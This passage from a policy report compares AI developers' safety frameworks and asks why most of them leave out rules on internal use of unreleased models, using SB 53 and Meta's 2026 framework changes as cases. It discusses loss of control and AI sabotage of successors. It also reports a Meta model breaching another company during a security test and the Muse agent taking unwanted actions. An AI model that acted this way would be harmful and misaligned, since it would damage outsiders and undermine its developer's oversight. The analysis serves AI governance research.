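| Staff mainly use other companies' models | Possibly Microsoft and Naver | Inference |
| Lawyers avoid promises that a regulator can enforce | Possibly xAI | Inference |

### Misuse by outsiders and irreversible releases

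A developer that mainly fears misuse has little reason to write rules for its staff. If one person in a million would use a model to build a weapon, an app with 10 million users would have about ten such people. A company with 5,000 employees would have roughly a 1 in 200 chance of employing one.

Several companies describe risk in terms of what people could do with their models. Amazon's thresholds concern capabilities that could harm the public "if misused", and both of G42's thresholds concern attacks by people. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* leaves malicious fine-tuning out of its testing because it assumes a user who cannot access the weights. That assumption fits people chatting with Meta AI, but some researchers at Meta can access the weights.

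The way a company selects risks can have the same effect. In 2025, Meta included a catastrophe in its framework only if it met four criteria:

- Meta could identify a causal path to it and simulate part of that path.
- The harm would be large and devastating.
- Nobody could bring it about with existing tools.
- Its effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

A cyberattack can meet all four criteria. A company gradually losing control of agents that write most of its code is much harder to simulate, and the harm might not be immediate. Meta kept the four criteria in 2026 but added loss of control. It now treats the failure of a control mechanism, such as the ability to monitor a model, as the outcome to prevent, because it cannot foresee all the harms that might follow. Meta may therefore have left loss of control out earlier partly because of its method.

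Fear of misuse explains less well why Microsoft, Amazon and Magic leave out internal use. All three list automated AI research or a similar capability among the dangers they cover, and that danger can arise without a malicious user.

Publishing weights gives a developer a further reason to regard keeping a model in-house as safe. It cannot recall the weights once others have downloaded them, so not releasing them is the cautious choice. When Meta tests safeguards, it considers attackers who can send requests to a closed product, and for open weights it also considers attackers who can retrain the model.

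But the irreversibility of releasing weights is a weak explanation for why most of the twelve leave internal use out. A developer can withdraw access to a model it has kept internal, but it can't undo harm the model has already done. Meta evidently did not consider internal use entirely safe even when it published weights, since it counted internal deployment as a release. Amazon, which sells access to its Nova models through its cloud service, says less about internal use than Meta did.

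### Reviews built around a launch

Large product companies already had staff, procedures and deadlines for approving product launches. Adding questions about weapons to an existing review takes less work than setting up a new one, and a launch date gives reviewers a point by which they can refuse. Internal use often has no such date. It can grow within a month from a few researchers trying an early version to half the department depending on it.

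Meta has a mandatory risk review for new launches across the company, and describes its framework as building on the processes that have guided its research and products for years. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) shows the same focus on launches. On 2 September, Meta released the model to users of its coding tool and its API, but held back the "max reasoning" mode until it had finished additional safety testing, a delay that would not by itself stop Meta's engineers from using the mode.

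A product company may also regard staff use as part of the review, and so not think to review the staff use itself. One example is Meta's personal agent, Muse, an app that can act on a user's computer and phone. According to Lebanon24's *رسائل وأرصدة مصرفية لا تخص أصحابها.. خلل يلاحق ميوز التابع لـميتا*, a Meta spokeswoman called testing by employees an essential part of product development and said that they use versions of Muse that differ from the public one, trying out features it may not have. Employee testing is a sensible way to find faults in a shopping assistant but, as with Microsoft's pilot teams, it is less reassuring for an agent that could sabotage its successor.

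This explanation fits Cohere and Naver well, since Cohere runs its final check near launch and Naver reviews services before launching them. It fits Microsoft and Amazon less well, because both had internal procedures they could have attached their frameworks to. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard covers applications it builds for employees, and Amazon promises a security review of all its software and AI projects. The companies would still have had to decide that those procedures should cover catastrophic risk.

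The laboratories launch products too, so a launch review alone can't explain why other developers leave internal use out. It better explains why rules on internal use remain thinner than rules on release, even at Meta.

### Weak models and borrowed ones

A developer may believe that its models cannot yet do the things that make internal use dangerous. NVIDIA said in 2025 that it was not developing frontier models. That year, Meta wrote that the catastrophes in its framework "do not reflect current capabilities of our models", and that it wanted to avoid spreading its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks". Even in April 2026, Meta judged Muse Spark too limited for the sustained, creative work that could accelerate AI development beyond the company's ability to evaluate it.

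These beliefs may well have been correct, but they don't justify the omission, because a framework consists largely of conditional promises about future models. By Meta's own account, its models in 2025 were also below its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, and it wrote those thresholds anyway. The weakness of its models therefore doesn't explain why it prepared for those dangers but not for the dangers of internal use.

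A judgement that a model is weak can also become outdated within months. On AIRS-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which 100 represents the best human results, Muse Spark scored 64.8 in Meta's April report and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 77.0 in its July report. Part of the gain may come from changes to the test, since the score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also rose between the two reports, from 78.5 to 83.0. A company that waits until its models are strong enough to need a rule may have only one or two product cycles to write it.

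xAI does not fit this explanation at all. It advertises that Grok 4.6 beat every competitor it tested on tasks from xAI's own research, yet the June 2026 edition of its framework has no express rule on internal use.

A related possible reason is that these developers' engineers work mostly with other companies' models. A developer whose staff prefer a competitor's coding agent might see little need for rules on using its own unreleased model internally, and might assume the competitor has dealt with the risk. No company in this comparison has given this reason.

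The indirect evidence is modest. *Life After Llama*, an article on Muse Spark's launch, reports that the model scored 47 on an independent coding index, behind GPT-5.4 at 57, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 51. A Meta engineer free to choose might have picked one of those models instead. Microsoft screens other companies' models only after heavy fine-tuning, and Naver combines its own models with those of others in its services.

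However, a developer that uses another company's model internally still needs a rule for that use. Anthropic's framework governs what Anthropic does with Claude, but not which of Naver's systems an engineer may connect Claude to. If outside models did most of a developer's internal work, the developer would have reason to write a rule that covered them too.

Staff also use their own company's models for jobs that outside models may not do. xAI used Grok 4.5 to produce training examples for Grok 4.6. By September 2026, Meta was describing months of broad adoption of its coding tool, Muse Code, though this doesn't show how much its own engineers used it. To test this explanation, outsiders would need to know what share of a company's code comes from its own models and what share comes from other companies' models. xAI once proposed to measure the share from its own models, then dropped the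 item from its framework.

### Promises that a regulator can enforce

Lawyers may advise a company not to make promises it could easily break, particularly now that SB 53 penalises large developers for not following their own frameworks. If a company promised that no engineer would use a model before its review was complete, giving one team access a day early would break the promise. A company is unlikely to admit that it left out a safety rule to avoid liability, so the lack of such an admission is weak evidence for or against this explanation.

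xAI is the best example. Its condition on "the use of the model" is harder to apply to staff than the sentence it replaced, but it could also bind xAI more tightly, which would be odd if a lawyer wrote it to limit liability.

This explanation fits the dates poorly, because Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published frameworks without a rule on internal use in February 2025, months before California passed SB 53. Older laws against misleading the public or investors may already have made their lawyers cautious, but that caution would have applied equally to promises about launches, which the companies did make.

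Since January 2026, large developers have faced a legal risk if their safety frameworks don't mention internal use, so a cautious lawyer should prefer a vague sentence on it to none. Microsoft's February 2026 framework has no such sentence. Its lawyers may have thought the general wording was enough, or the omission may have had another cause.

Meta's 2026 edition is also hard to reconcile with a general fear of enforcement, because its hold on models that pass the first cyber tests is precise enough for a regulator to check. Legal caution is more visible in qualifications, such as Meta's promise to protect the weights of its most dangerous models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A company that can qualify its promises this way does not need to omit a subject to protect itself.

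### What changed at Meta in April 2026

Meta is the most useful test of these explanations because it changed both its release strategy and its framework within fourteen months. In February 2025, Meta wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models". *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) dates Meta's turn away from open models to after it bought 49% of Scale AI, a data company, for $14.3 billion later that year. Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer and reorganised its AI research.

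The first result was a closed model, Muse Spark, which Meta presented in *Introducing Muse Spark* on 8 April 2026, one day after the date on its new framework. The change may not be permanent, since *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the Muse family would include new open models.

If keeping models closed led Meta to pay more attention to internal deployment, open-weight developers might be silent about it because they release their weights. But SB 53 also took effect between the two editions, and Meta added loss of control to the risks it covers. These three possible causes overlap in time, so their effects can't be told apart by timing, and the wording of the new edition is more informative.

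| Change in the April 2026 edition | Cause that fits best | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Regular assessments of internal use, with summaries for authorities | SB 53 | The law requires similar summaries from large developers |
| Coverage of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | SB 53 | The law uses the same number and also counts fine-tuning |
| Loss of control judged about as likely in internal deployment as elsewhere | Loss-of-control domain | Meta does not make this claim about weapons or cyberattacks |
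| Tests of whether a model can do an AI researcher's work | Loss-of-control domain | California's definition of catastrophic risk omits automated research |
| Internal deployment separated from use in Meta's products | Turn to closed models | Meta now had a leading model that only its products offered |
| No stated intention to keep releasing models openly | Turn to closed models | The old sentence no longer matched the strategy |

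The resemblance to SB 53 is strong, and Meta's new protection for employees who report violations strengthens it. The law's influence is still an inference, because Meta doesn't mention any law in its change log. The causes may also have influenced each other. Under SB 53, a model that evades its developer's control is a possible source of catastrophe, so the law may have encouraged Meta to add loss of control to its framework. New leadership is another possible cause, since Wang's team might have written a different framework whatever the law or release strategy.

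None of the three causes explains why Meta mentioned internal deployment in February 2025. Meta was still publishing its models' weights, its framework did not cover loss of control, and California had not yet passed SB 53. Meta's turn to closed models came later, so it can't be why the company first considered internal deployment.

No single cause explains the silence on internal use in other companies' frameworks. Amazon sells closed models and has no express rule on internal use. xAI added its sentence on internal use two days before SB 53 took effect, which suggests that the law mattered, but removed it six months later while the law was still in force. Microsoft added loss of control to its framework in 2026 without adding a rule on internal use. Naver dropped loss of control that year, along with its only evaluation that covered unlaunched systems.

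Most plausibly, SB 53 led Meta to promise assessments and reports, while the risk of losing control of its models gave it a substantive reason to worry about its own staff's use of them. The turn to closed models probably contributed least, because the changes it explains best don't require Meta to do anything about internal use.

This supports the misuse explanation more than the one about irreversible releases. Meta treated internal deployment as another form of release while it considered only malicious users. When it later considered a danger that needs no malicious user, it acknowledged that it could arise as easily inside the company as outside. Microsoft's example suggests that developers who recognize this do not always make a rule about it.

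### Harm from a model without customers

An unreleased model looks safe to developers who fear misuse or irreversible release, because no outsider can use it. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company during a security test by an outside evaluator (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). A model can therefore harm outsiders without instructions from a customer.

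The disclosure does not establish that the model was unreleased. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed sources who identify it as Muse Spark 1.1. That model had been in public preview since 9 July, and the date of the test is not public. But in judging whether unreleased models are safe, the launch date matters less than the fact that the harm arose in a test, because a model has much the same abilities the day before its launch as the day after.

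The disclosure also does not show that ordinary staff use is dangerous. Engineers usually ask a model to fix code, not to attack systems as evaluators do. Requiring Meta's engineers to wait for test results would not have prevented this breach, because the testing caused it. To prevent such breaches, a developer needs rules on how evaluators contain a model, even if its staff never use the model for regular work.

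Reports on the Muse agent come closer to describing regular use. Reuters' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* describes more than two dozen internal posts about the agent's unwanted actions since its launch in September, many of them from a group where employees report problems. One employee who had never discussed banking with the agent received bank balances and feared they were someone else's. Meta called the examples isolated incidents and attributed many of the apparent mix-ups to hallucination, in which a model makes things up.

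These incidents are far less serious than the catastrophes that safety frameworks address, and they involve an app already available to the public. But the employees were using the agent in their daily lives, and nobody had asked it to do harm. A framework limited to malicious users would not cover such behaviour, even from a more capable agent with access to Meta's training systems.
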